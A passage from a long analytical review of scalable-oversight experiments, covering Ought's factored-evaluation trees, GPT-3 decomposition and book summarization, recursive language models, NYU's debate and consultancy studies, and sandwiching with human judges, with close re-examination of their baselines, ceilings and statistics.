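| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

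These figures need careful interpretation, although accuracy seems to rise steadily with depth. Rejecting every claim would score 51%, because slightly more than half were false. The 55% at depth 0 comes from accepting two true claims on the basis of judgments that contained no information. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which can produce a small improvement from noise, as the depth-0 result shows.

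The rows also cover different sets of trees. Ought said it had restricted its analysis to the 49 trees with enough judgments, but the counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51. Depth 1 was right about 33 of 51 trees, and depth 2 about 34 of 49. One of the two extra trees had a true claim and the other a false one. Depending on how many of those two depth 1 got right, it scored between 31 and 33 on the shared 49 trees, which is one to three trees behind depth 2.

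The best rules for accepting a claim also differed greatly between the two depths. The best setting used the 30th percentile with a threshold of 69% at depth 1, and the 1st percentile, practically the lowest judgment anyone gave, with a threshold of 23% at depth 2. Ought had set a threshold before the experiment, but it wasn't useful because the set-up had changed too much since the earlier work.

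Ought reported three other settings for depth 2, with accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. The same judgments can therefore give accuracies from 55% to 69%, a much wider range than the gap between depths 1 and 2. Accuracy varied this much because the judges disagreed so much. On most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false, so the result depended heavily on how Ought treated the few sceptical judges.

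### Why a clean baseline wasn't enough

The depth-0 check established that judges knew nothing without evidence. Moving from depth 0 to depth 1 gives them evidence but doesn't split up the work, since a single judge sees the claim with all its quotes and makes the whole decision. An improvement between these depths shows that well-chosen quotes help people judge a text they haven't read, but it isn't evidence for decomposition.

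The work is divided only at depth 2, so the baseline for decomposition is depth 1, which scored 65%. Depth 2's lead of one to three trees is far too small to distinguish from chance. Ought acknowledged its results didn't show whether the two depths differ, and called this comparison one of the most interesting things to follow up.

Parts of the design should have helped depth 2. Depth-2 judges of the main claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges could read only 200 characters of supporting quotes, though some of the extra text was standard wording that added nothing. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, which could not happen at depth 1. Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments when participants said that seeing other steps had influenced them. The Ought employees who wrote the claims were also told to choose ones that depth-2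 trees would support best.

Other choices may have reduced the benefit of a second layer. Small trees can't support a long chain of reasoning, so the claims had to stay close to the text, and a couple of quotes may be enough to support such claims. If most of the claims were like this, few were movable in the comparison between depths 1 and 2, even though nearly all were movable when the judges started with no evidence.

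Ought hoped to show eventually that accuracy keeps rising with depth, and that deep trees could handle claims about whole collections of books. A reader later commented on Owain Evans's LessWrong post about the study that the experiments did "not seem very conclusive". The reader had found no follow-ups and asked what had happened to them.

### What went wrong in the arguments

Ought also examined individual errors, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At this setting, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Many errors had several causes, so the counts below overlap.

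Some claims were too ambiguous to have a clear answer. Ought blamed a doubtful or poorly defined claim for three of the nine false acceptances and six of the 12 false rejections. These nine trees are 18% of the test, several times the difference between depths 1 and 2. Even a judge who read the entire review might disagree with the expert about these claims, so they affect the score as errors in an answer key would. Ought suggested having several people check each claim before anyone builds an argument for it.

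In eight of the nine false acceptances, the individual steps were still too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited about its politics. The reviewer was in fact pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations and nothing in the review stated the flaw.

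These failures are the most relevant to decomposition, because each judge had a small piece of work and still got it wrong. It may still be possible to divide the work further. Ought believed that smaller steps, more practice and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but it hadn't tested any of these.

Sometimes the evidence was too spread out for short quotes. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as rich "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Other clues in the review, such as a mention that one of them had finished college, made this clear, but they were scattered over as many as 5,000 characters, and the rebuttal could quote only 200. Evidence that was ambiguous or too indirect for a small argument contributed to three of the false acceptances and six of the false rejections.

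A larger tree might gather enough of the scattered clues to convince a judge. But if a judgment depends on the effect of a whole passage, cutting the passage into pieces may destroy the evidence, however many pieces there are. Experiments with only two-layer trees can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### GPT-3 and nested sums

Language models made much larger tests possible. In 2021 the research group EleutherAI tried decomposition on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before and which was poor at arithmetic. One task was to evaluate sums with several layers of brackets, such as (6 × (5 × 2 − 3) − 9). The model had to give the answer immediately in the direct version, while in the stepwise version it rewrote the sum one operation at a time until only a number was left. Both versions began with ten worked examples.

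This is a loose form of decomposition, because a single model writes all the steps in one response and can see its earlier work. EleutherAI's second task divided the work among separate calls to GPT-3. It defined a chain of functions, each of which used the previous one twice, so the number of calculations grew exponentially with depth. The calls worked out which values were needed, calculated them, and combined the results.

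| Task | Depth | Direct | Stepwise or divided | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested sums | 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 51 | 11 |
| Nested sums | 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 35 | 14 |
| Nested sums | 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 16 | 13 |
| Branching functions | 1 | 2.8% | 22.0% | 19 | 10 |
| Branching functions | 2 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 5 | 10 |
| Branching functions | 3 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1 | – |

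The direct answers left a lot of room for improvement, and the first gain was very large. When EleutherAI padded the direct version with blank spaces to match the length of the longer responses, scores fell slightly, so the gain didn't come simply from giving the model more computation.

How the benefit of decomposition changes with depth depends on how it is measured. As nested sums get deeper, the benefit shrinks from 51 to 16 percentage points, the ratio of the two scores grows from about 4 to about 11, and the odds ratio hardly changes. All three descriptions are correct, so the table doesn't support a simple claim that decomposition becomes more or less useful as sums get deeper. On the branching functions at depth 3, both scores are so close to zero that comparing them is nearly useless.

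The falling stepwise scores do show errors compounding, since one wrong intermediate value usually spoils the final answer. Accuracy at depth 2 was 59% of accuracy at depth 1. The same proportional drop at depth 3 would have left it at 23%, but it was 17%. Individual steps therefore probably also became harder, because the model had to copy out longer expressions. The share of malformed responses, many of them with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46%.

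EleutherAI also reports that the share of incorrect steps rose from 34% to 80%. But these figures are almost identical to the shares of wrong final answers, which were 34%, 61% and 83%. If an early wrong value makes all the later steps wrong, the share of incorrect steps includes both new mistakes and those carried over from earlier steps, so it doesn't measure how much harder each step became.

The third task showed a clear floor effect. MathQA consists of mathematical word problems with five options each, so guessing scores 20%. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, with or without examples of worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that the solutions skipped too much reasoning and that the data were noisy. Either could be right, and the result doesn't show how well GPT-3 would have done if the problems had been split up better.

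### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI tried decomposition on a much more natural task. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left, usually after three rounds of combining.

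The people who trained the model also worked on one piece at a time. They wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, looking only at the text the model had received for that step. Reading a whole book took them over 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, in total more than 50 times as long as working on a single piece. Decomposition made it practical to collect feedback on this task.

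Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary.

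Roughly four-fifths of the model's summaries must then have scored 4 or less, so the average can't have been much above 4.3, which was clearly worse than the average for human summaries. But the scores weren't all at the bottom of the scale. Raters preferred models trained on people's choices to models that had only imitated written examples, and for the bigger model this difference was large enough to detect. Some summaries from the models that only imitated examples did come close to the floor, including a summary of the novel *Transcendent Kingdom* that scored 1.5.

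These scores don't show whether decomposition produced better summaries, because every model in the comparison used it. Wu and colleagues varied the model's size and training method, but they had no model that summarized a whole book directly. They thought such a baseline would probably have been infeasible, because the model couldn't read that much text and the human time they had spent would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 books.

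OpenAI's comparison with other researchers' systems doesn't fill the gap, because those systems couldn't read whole books either. For *BookSum*, Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues (2021) created a set of books with reference summaries and tested several models on it. Each model summarized every paragraph separately, and the researchers joined the summaries in which the model was most confident. OpenAI's model beat these models by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. This shows that summarizing the summaries, with a large and well-trained model, works better than picking out the best paragraph summaries.

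The errors resemble those in Ought's film arguments. The model reported a marriage proposal in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks for a character's hand, but the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request was for a dance. Raters scored the full-book summaries well below the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level reached the final text. Without a direct baseline, nobody could say whether a model that read the whole book would have made fewer mistakes.

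Wu and colleagues also tested whether another model could answer questions about a story from its summary. A check like Ought's depth-0 test had the opposite result here. GPT-3 answered the questions about as well as the best published system without seeing any summary, apparently because it remembered the books. Good answers from GPT-3 would therefore have shown little about the summaries, and the main results used a different model.

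In a smaller test, the researchers included the question at every step of summarizing. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could then be answered correctly, compared with 10 from the ordinary summaries. The difference is substantial, but it is between two ways of decomposing the task.

### Later comparisons with direct answers

Researchers could include the missing baseline once models could read longer texts. In *NexusSum*, Kim and Kim (2025) compared summaries that the same model produced directly and in stages, scoring each by how close its meaning was to that of a reference summary. On books, the staged method scored 70.7 and the direct one 46.4. But the books averaged about 159,000 tokens, and the direct method had to cut off text that didn't fit. Film scripts give a fairer comparison because they averaged only 40,000 tokens, and the gap there was smaller (65.7 to 54.8). The staged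 method also adjusted the length of its summaries, which accounts for part of the gain.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, addressed Ought's question about depth more directly. Their system keeps a long text outside the model, which writes code to search it and can call other models to work on the pieces. On a test about pairs of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 without the system, 43.9 when it could write code but not call other models, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 with one, two and three levels of calls. More than half of the total gain came without any calls to other models, but the extra levels seem to have helped too.

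That test had only 20 questions. On a related test with 50 questions, going from one level to three raised the score from 56 to 58, a difference of one question. On a third test, the system already scored 88 without calling other models, and extra levels raised this only to 92.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method with two other models and found that a second level never helped, but some of the baselines made this hard to interpret. On a simple search task, both models scored 100% directly, so splitting up the work could not raise their scores. On a 20-question version of the 50-question test, one model scored 0% directly and 42% with one level of calls. When working directly, it had found the answers but lost the marks because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, so the increase doesn't show that splitting up the work helped it find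 them. The other model scored 87% directly, 60% with one level and 55% with two.

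## 2022: Null results from single-turn and two-turn debate

Ought had lowered its baseline to chance by hiding the text from the judges. In 2022, researchers at New York University used a milder restriction, letting judges open the text but giving them too little time to read it. In both of their experiments on short debates, judges who saw the debaters' arguments did no better than judges who didn't. Several explanations fit these null results, including faults in the test and others that would count against debate itself.

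### Using reading time in place of expertise

Both experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had collected the questions for *QuALITY* from writers who read each text in full. To find the hard questions, they gave five people 45 seconds with the text. About half of the 6,737 questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the five got them wrong. On a sample of the questions, the majority answer of three readers with unlimited time was right 93.5% of the time, or 89.1% on the hard ones.

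This makes it easy to create experts and laypeople, since anyone who reads the story becomes an expert on it and a time limit keeps everyone else ignorant enough to need help. But people get better at working under a time limit. The hurried readers answered 39.5% of these four-option questions correctly in the first round of data collection and 58.4% in the last, probably because they had learned to search a text quickly. Their score rose even though the writers were earning bonuses for questions that hurried readers would miss.

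### Ninety seconds with a story and two arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported the first experiment in April 2022, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They reduced each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for one of the options in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three snippets from the story. The published set has 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions.

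The researchers recruited 194 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A judge could take any amount of time over the question and the two options, but then had only 90 seconds with the material. There were three conditions:

- the story alone
- the story and both sides' snippets
- the story, the snippets and the arguments

Clicking on a snippet took the judge to that place in the story. Three judges answered each question, and nobody judged the same question in more than one condition.

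The paper's appendix gives accuracies for three groups of questions, grouped by how the researchers chose the wrong option. In the first group, most of the hurried readers in the earlier study had chosen that option. In the second, people who read the whole text had found it the most tempting. In the third, it met both criteria.

| Wrong option | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
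|---|---|---|---|
| Met both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Tempted full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions met both criteria, so overall accuracy must be between 65% and 69% with the story alone, about 73% with snippets added, and 70% or 71% with both snippets and arguments. Snippets raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and adding arguments lowered it by 2 or 3. In all three rows, accuracy was highest with snippets but no arguments and lowest with the story alone. The order was the same when the researchers counted only the questions that at least two of the three judges got right.

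If the roughly 4,400 judgments in each condition had been independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points. But the same judges answered many questions, so the judgments weren't independent and the small drop may be noise. Even so, it's unlikely that the arguments had a large benefit that went undetected.

A separate pilot with 55 judges tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the limit made almost no difference to accuracy.

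### Counter-arguments and better judges

The writers in the first experiment had argued without seeing each other's work, so no argument pointed out the flaws in the opposing one. In October, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested whether rebuttals would help. New writers read the existing arguments and wrote a counter-argument to each, adding more snippets if they wanted.

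The researchers also changed the judging. They hired 32 freelancers, gave them a pilot task, and kept the 16 who did best once they could see the story. These judges had up to five minutes to answer each question. After a second round of material, they had up to five more minutes to answer it again. The second round included the counter-arguments in the condition with arguments, while in the comparison condition the judges saw only the story and snippets.

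Judges could also abstain. Under the first set of bonuses, which the paper calls "simple", abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so a second, stricter set raised that threshold to 75%. The last column below excludes abstentions.

| Incentive | Judgment | Arguments | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
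|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Simple | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Simple | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Simple | Second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Strict | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Strict | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Strict | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
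| Strict | Second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the simple incentive, judges who answered were correct about 3 percentage points less often with arguments than without them. Under the strict incentive, this difference disappeared. The researchers excluded abstentions and ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. They found no significant effect of the arguments, the second round or the incentive, and no sign that the effect of any one depended on the others.

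The paper's statistics imply, though, that the analysis included only 13 judges. The experiment was small enough that it could easily have missed a true difference of two points in either direction, since detecting one reliably takes thousands of judgments per condition.

### Could the judges find the answers themselves?

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), from the same university, suggest in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that judges in both experiments may have paid little attention to the arguments because they learned much more from skimming the story.

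Completion times in the first experiment fit this suspicion. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Two maximum-length arguments, about 170 words in total, would take around 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, and even arguments half that long would take 20. The typical judge must have skipped much of the arguments or read less of everything else.

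Judges also hurried because of how they were paid. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so finishing quickly raised their hourly pay. That may be why extending the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds had so little effect.

But inattention doesn't fully explain the null result. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 51 said they had used the arguments, and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them. The other 19 answers were unclear. If a quarter of the judges ignored the arguments, this would reduce any measured benefit by only about a quarter. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who said they didn't, but there was no such difference for the arguments. This is weak evidence because judges chose what to read, but it doesn't suggest that the arguments greatly helped those who paid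 attention.

The judges in the first experiment also did not find most of the answers by searching the story. With the story alone, they scored about 67% choosing between two options, while the hurried readers in Pang and colleagues' tests of the questions averaged 48.2% choosing among four. If people guess blindly whenever they don't know the answer, the judges knew about 34% of the answers and the earlier readers knew about 31%. The comparison is rough because the questions and the people differed somewhat, but it suggests that the 90-second limit worked fairly well and that judges needed help with around two-thirds of the questions.

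The October judges, by contrast, had five minutes, enough to read about a quarter of a 5,000-word story, and two judgments allowed up to ten minutes, enough for half. In the pilot, the median judge spent about two minutes on the judgment with the story available, so many probably didn't use all their time. Those who did could have found a lot on their own.

### A baseline that contained part of the debate

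Both papers mainly compare judges who had only snippets with judges who had snippets and arguments. But the debaters chose the snippets, each searching the whole story for the passages that best supported one answer. Judges in the baseline received these passages from both sides, so they were already getting part of the treatment that the experiment was meant to test.

This matters because evidence is a large part of what a debate provides. If the quotations count as part of the debate, the unaided baseline in the first experiment is the story alone, and debate raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. That gain is small, but the comparison behind the paper's title found a decrease.

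Judges with arguments did no better than judges with only the snippets, so the arguments apparently added nothing to the evidence. This is a fair test of the arguments, but it doesn't show whether a hurried reader is better off with a debate than without one. The relevant comparison for that is between the first and last columns of the table, where the debate comes out slightly ahead.

The gain seems to come from the snippets, since they helped more without the arguments. Elasky and colleagues draw a similar lesson in their review of this work. Debate helps less when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of its benefit elsewhere comes from finding evidence for the judge. Testing snippets chosen by a neutral person would show whether competition improves the evidence. If those snippets helped as much, a good search tool could replace both debaters.

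The October experiment had no condition with the story alone. The researchers left it out because the first experiment had already shown that snippets help, and they were now interested in the arguments. That was reasonable, but without this baseline the results can't show whether people answer better with a two-turn debate than on their own, despite what the title suggests. They show only what the arguments add for people who already have the debaters' evidence.

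### Were the debates too short?

After the first null result, the obvious next step was to add a round of rebuttals, so that each side could point out when the other had quoted a passage out of context. The October table shows directly whether the rebuttals helped, because each judge answered both before and after the second round.

Under the simple incentive, the share of correct answers among judges with arguments fell from 72.8% to 72.2% after they read the counter-arguments. Under the strict incentive, it rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but it also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who had no arguments, so the gain with counter-arguments was only 0.7 points larger.

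Poor writing is unlikely to explain the null results. The researchers read the stories behind a sample of the debates and scored the arguments out of 10 for how close they came to the best case available. The average scores for true and false arguments and counter-arguments were all between 7.1 and 7.9. About 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

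Michael and colleagues still think the format was too limited. The exchange ended after a single refutation, so writers never had to defend their arguments against criticism, and judges couldn't ask the debaters anything. On this view, rebuttals are useful mainly because debaters who expect them argue more honestly. A debater who expects the exchange to continue until the judge is satisfied has more reason to avoid claims that an opponent can expose. The October experiment couldn't have tested this, since the opening arguments came from the first experiment and their writers had no reason to expect a reply.

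Later work with AI debaters gives this explanation little support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained a model for single-turn debates and compared it with a model for two-turn debates.

In that 2024 paper, judges were equally accurate with both. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates about code and logic puzzles and saw no measurable change. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference either. These judges were AI models, and their tasks differed from that of a person skimming a story. The models may also have been poor at using the extra rounds. Still, there is no good reason to assume that a third or fourth round would have changed the 2022 null results.

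### Good arguments for wrong answers

Half of the arguments in these experiments defended a wrong answer, and some judges believed them. Under the simple incentive in October, judges with arguments were wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 17% for judges without them. They were also more often very confident in a wrong answer. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they fit the small drop in accuracy in April.

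In the first experiment, the writers had good reason to make false arguments persuasive, since they earned 50 cents each time a judge chose their wrong answer but only 10 cents for a right one. Wrong answers paid more because they are harder to defend. In the October ratings, the false opening arguments scored 7.2 for quality, almost as high as the 7.5 for the true ones. If both sides argue about equally well, their arguments may cancel out.

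There is also evidence that the arguments influenced judges for the wrong reasons. In the first experiment, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 points more likely to choose its answer. This suggests that judges didn't completely ignore the arguments, but true and false arguments were about equally long, so favoring longer ones couldn't make judges more accurate.

Unlike the others, this explanation counts against debate itself. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. That condition fails, at least in debates this short, if a skilled writer can defend a wrong answer to a hurried judge almost as well as a right one. A quarter of the judges in the survey drew their own conclusion and stopped trusting the arguments, which protected them from the false arguments but also kept them from learning what they could have from the true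 ones.

Some questions made the wrong answer easier to argue for. The researchers noticed that questions about a story's mood, for example, often had two defensible answers, with one merely better or more complete than the other. A debater could argue persuasively for the "wrong" answer to such a question without being dishonest, and a judge who accepted it would not have made much of a mistake.

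### How much can a ceiling explain?

In the October baseline, judges who saw no arguments and had the simple incentive got 17% of the questions wrong and abstained on another 8%. Arguments could not have fixed all of these, since even readers with unlimited time miss about 6.5% of the questions, or 11% of the hard ones. If each abstention counts as half a right answer, which is what a coin toss would earn, the baseline was about 79%. That leaves 10 to 15 points of headroom.

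The choice of judges probably reduced the headroom. In the first experiment, judges with snippets scored about 73%, which left 16 to 20 points of headroom. The October judges were the better half of a group that the researchers had already picked for reading and writing ability, so it isn't surprising that they needed less help. They also had much more time, and the design can't separate the effect of time from that of ability. Choosing careful judges makes the answers less noisy, but Bowman and colleagues instead left out their strongest participants.

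Even so, 10 to 15 points of headroom is enough to detect a strong protocol. Arguments that corrected half of the fixable errors without causing new ones would have raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. The first experiment had more headroom, and its snippets raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points, which shows that these judges could improve on these questions when given something helpful. A ceiling could therefore have hidden a small benefit from the arguments, but probably not a large one.

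Unlike a ceiling, misleading arguments can lower scores. Judges were already right on about 75% of the questions, so if arguments misled them on only one in 15 of those, the loss would cancel a gain of five percentage points in overall accuracy from the rest.

Average accuracy is the same whether arguments have no effect on judges or help and harm them equally. If the arguments have no effect, researchers might need better arguments or more patient judges, but if they help and harm equally, researchers might look for ways to expose false claims. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to count separately the questions on which arguments improved the judges' answers and those on which they made them worse.

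### The two papers' conclusions

Parrish and colleagues wrote that their first study was limited in scope and "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of a debate format. By October they had a second null result and concluded that for reading comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format", though they allowed that it might help elsewhere, for example with highly technical tasks.

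The second experiment was in most ways a weaker test than the first, so its null result adds less confidence than the first. It had far fewer judges, a higher baseline and no condition without the debaters' snippets. It did add evidence that arguments that had failed to help judges still didn't help after one round of rebuttals, which was the question it was designed to answer. It didn't show that debate is useless for reading comprehension, because debate did help on questions from the same dataset when Michael and colleagues later hid the stories from the judges.

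The April warning therefore fits both experiments better than the October conclusion does. The null results are fairly good evidence for a narrower claim, that a short written case for each answer is unlikely to help hurried readers much if they can open the text and already have well-chosen quotations from both sides.

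## 2022 to 2025: Tasks that unaided people fail and informed people solve

The judges in the 2022 debate experiments could open the stories, so they may have found some answers on their own. A cleaner test needs questions that people get wrong alone but someone with the right knowledge gets right. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described a way to choose such questions, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021).

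In sandwiching, researchers pick a task at which an AI model is better than one group of people and worse than another. They then look for ways to help the weaker group reach the judgments the stronger group would make. In one of Cotra's examples, expert engineers train a model to write short computer programs, and people who can't code then try to train it equally well. In another, people who barely know French try to match bilinguals at training a model to translate between French and English. Cotra expected that the weaker group might have to split the work among many people or get help from other models.

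Cotra wanted researchers to practise supervising models that have more knowledge than their supervisors. The design also guards against ceiling and floor effects, because the weaker group leaves room for improvement and the experts show that the questions are answerable. A model that outperforms the weaker group can also give them useful information, provided they can elicit it.

The experts must take no part until the results are evaluated. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a reader's rule that no data from experts should enter the training. Another reader suggested an easy way to create a weaker group, by giving people who could do the task too little time or hiding some of the facts from them. Researchers have since done both, and they have also kept using the original version, as in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), where people with little knowledge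 of software guide a model that is writing the requirements for a program.

### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues made the first attempt at sandwiching in 2022, using a chat model that often made mistakes. They took exam questions from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and reading questions from QuALITY, with the five-minute limit.

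| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model gained 18 of the about 33 points of headroom on MMLU and 28 of the about 45 on QuALITY. They beat the model by about 10 points on each task, so they weren't just copying its answers.

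The conditions for sandwiching were met less clearly on MMLU than on QuALITY. When given the questions without extra help, the model did no better than unaided people. It reached 65.6% only after seeing five solved examples and reasoning through each question 20 times, with an automatic scorer choosing the best attempt. Pooled answers from four people, weighted by confidence, scored 66.0% without any model. Pooled answers from people with the model scored 78.0%, a gain of 12 points rather than 18. The expert score for MMLU is also uncertain, because the benchmark's creators estimated what a committee of experts would achieve.

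Each condition used its own random sample of 100 questions, so one sample may have been easier. But even if the four participants' answers to each question carried no more information than one person's, chance differences between the samples would typically shift the result by only about 7 points. The participants also did the condition with the model first, so any benefit from practice would have raised their scores without the model and made the gain look smaller.

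Some of the participants' tactics were a kind of improvised decomposition. On MMLU, they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question. They also asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones. Bowman and colleagues didn't compare people who used these tactics with people who didn't, so the study doesn't show that decomposition caused the gain.

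### Leaving out the strongest participants

The human averages in the table cover four participants per task because Bowman and colleagues left out the strongest person in each group. Working alone, these two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, though they couldn't rule out cheating.

Both of these people did better alone than the model did with its best method, so they weren't the weaker group that sandwiching requires. Their scores were also within 6 points of the expert estimates.

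Leaving these participants out can't have produced the overall result. If each had scored the same with the model as without it, including them would have cut the average gain from 18 to 15 points on MMLU and from 28 to 23 on QuALITY. If the model had misled them enough to lower their scores to the other participants' level, the gains would still have been 13 points on MMLU and 20 on QuALITY. To cancel the gain on MMLU, the fifth participant's score would have had to fall from 84% to 11%.

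The exclusion creates a selection effect, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. Any real group of supervisors will include some people who know a lot, and a confident but mistaken model might make their answers worse.

They also used the same scores to choose whom to leave out and to calculate the baseline. This lowers the baseline slightly, because people with the highest scores tend to have had some good luck. On 100 questions, luck typically moves a person's score by 4 or 5 points, so it can't explain gaps of 27 and 40 points. Luck would matter in a study that excluded people for being 5 or 10 points ahead. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the cut-off in advance and screening people on separate questions.

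### Judges who never see the story

Michael and colleagues hid the QuALITY stories from their judges. A judge saw a question, two answers and whatever the debaters wrote. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In 91% of debates, judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right before they read any arguments. The stories were fictional, so general knowledge was of little use.

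The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge talked to one informed party, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge could read as much text as in a debate. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies.

Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest attainable score was about 92.5%. The debaters had read the stories, and afterwards they rated 10% of the official answers as arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. The true maximum could be higher, because a debater may guess which answer the question writer had in mind without agreeing with it.

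The judges also received a score that rewarded well-judged confidence. If a judge gave the right answer a probability of *p* and continued for *t* rounds, the score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who stopped immediately and reported 50% would score −1. Human debates averaged −0.89, but human consultancies averaged −1.24, worse than stopping immediately, even though judges in them were right 74% of the time. Long conversations lower the score, but confident mistakes lower it much more. A judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer loses over 4 points.

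### Why GPT-4 debaters showed no advantage

Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, still with human judges. The judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

A likely explanation is that GPT-4 wasn't good enough at debating. A debate can improve on a consultancy only if the opponent finds passages that the other side left out or explains what is wrong with its argument. GPT-4 debaters together quoted about 127 new characters per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and the judge had already seen 35% of what GPT-4 quoted. Judges gave GPT-4 debaters an average of 1.6 out of 5 for responding to each other's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. This would be a floor effect caused by the debaters' lack of skill, even though 78% is far from the bottom of the scale.

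GPT-4 was also worse than people at deceiving the judge, which made the consultancy baseline harder for debate to beat. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Relative to the human version, judge accuracy rose by 6 points under consultancy and fell by 6 under debate, so debate went from a 10-point lead to a 2-point deficit.

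The small sample is another possible explanation, since 87 debates and 76 consultancies are too few to rule out a modest advantage for debate. Michael and colleagues also suggest that better prompts might have made GPT-4 a stronger debater.

### Headroom over guessing and over consultancy

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger AI debaters on questions from the same collection. The main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. The judges were people or AI models, and none could see the story.

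Khan and colleagues also measured how often judges were right without help. For AI judges, this checked that the model hadn't memorized the stories. To measure the ceiling, they tested an AI judge that could read the full text. They didn't run this test with people, so they used the 89% that readers scored in earlier work on QuALITY. They expected the true figure to be higher because they had kept only questions that all of those readers got right.

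The table compares the two studies. The 50% for Michael and colleagues comes from their judges' stated probabilities. The real figure may be higher, since people in Khan and colleagues' study scored 60% when they had to choose without help.

| Study and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text | Debate minus no help | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% | 34 | 10 |
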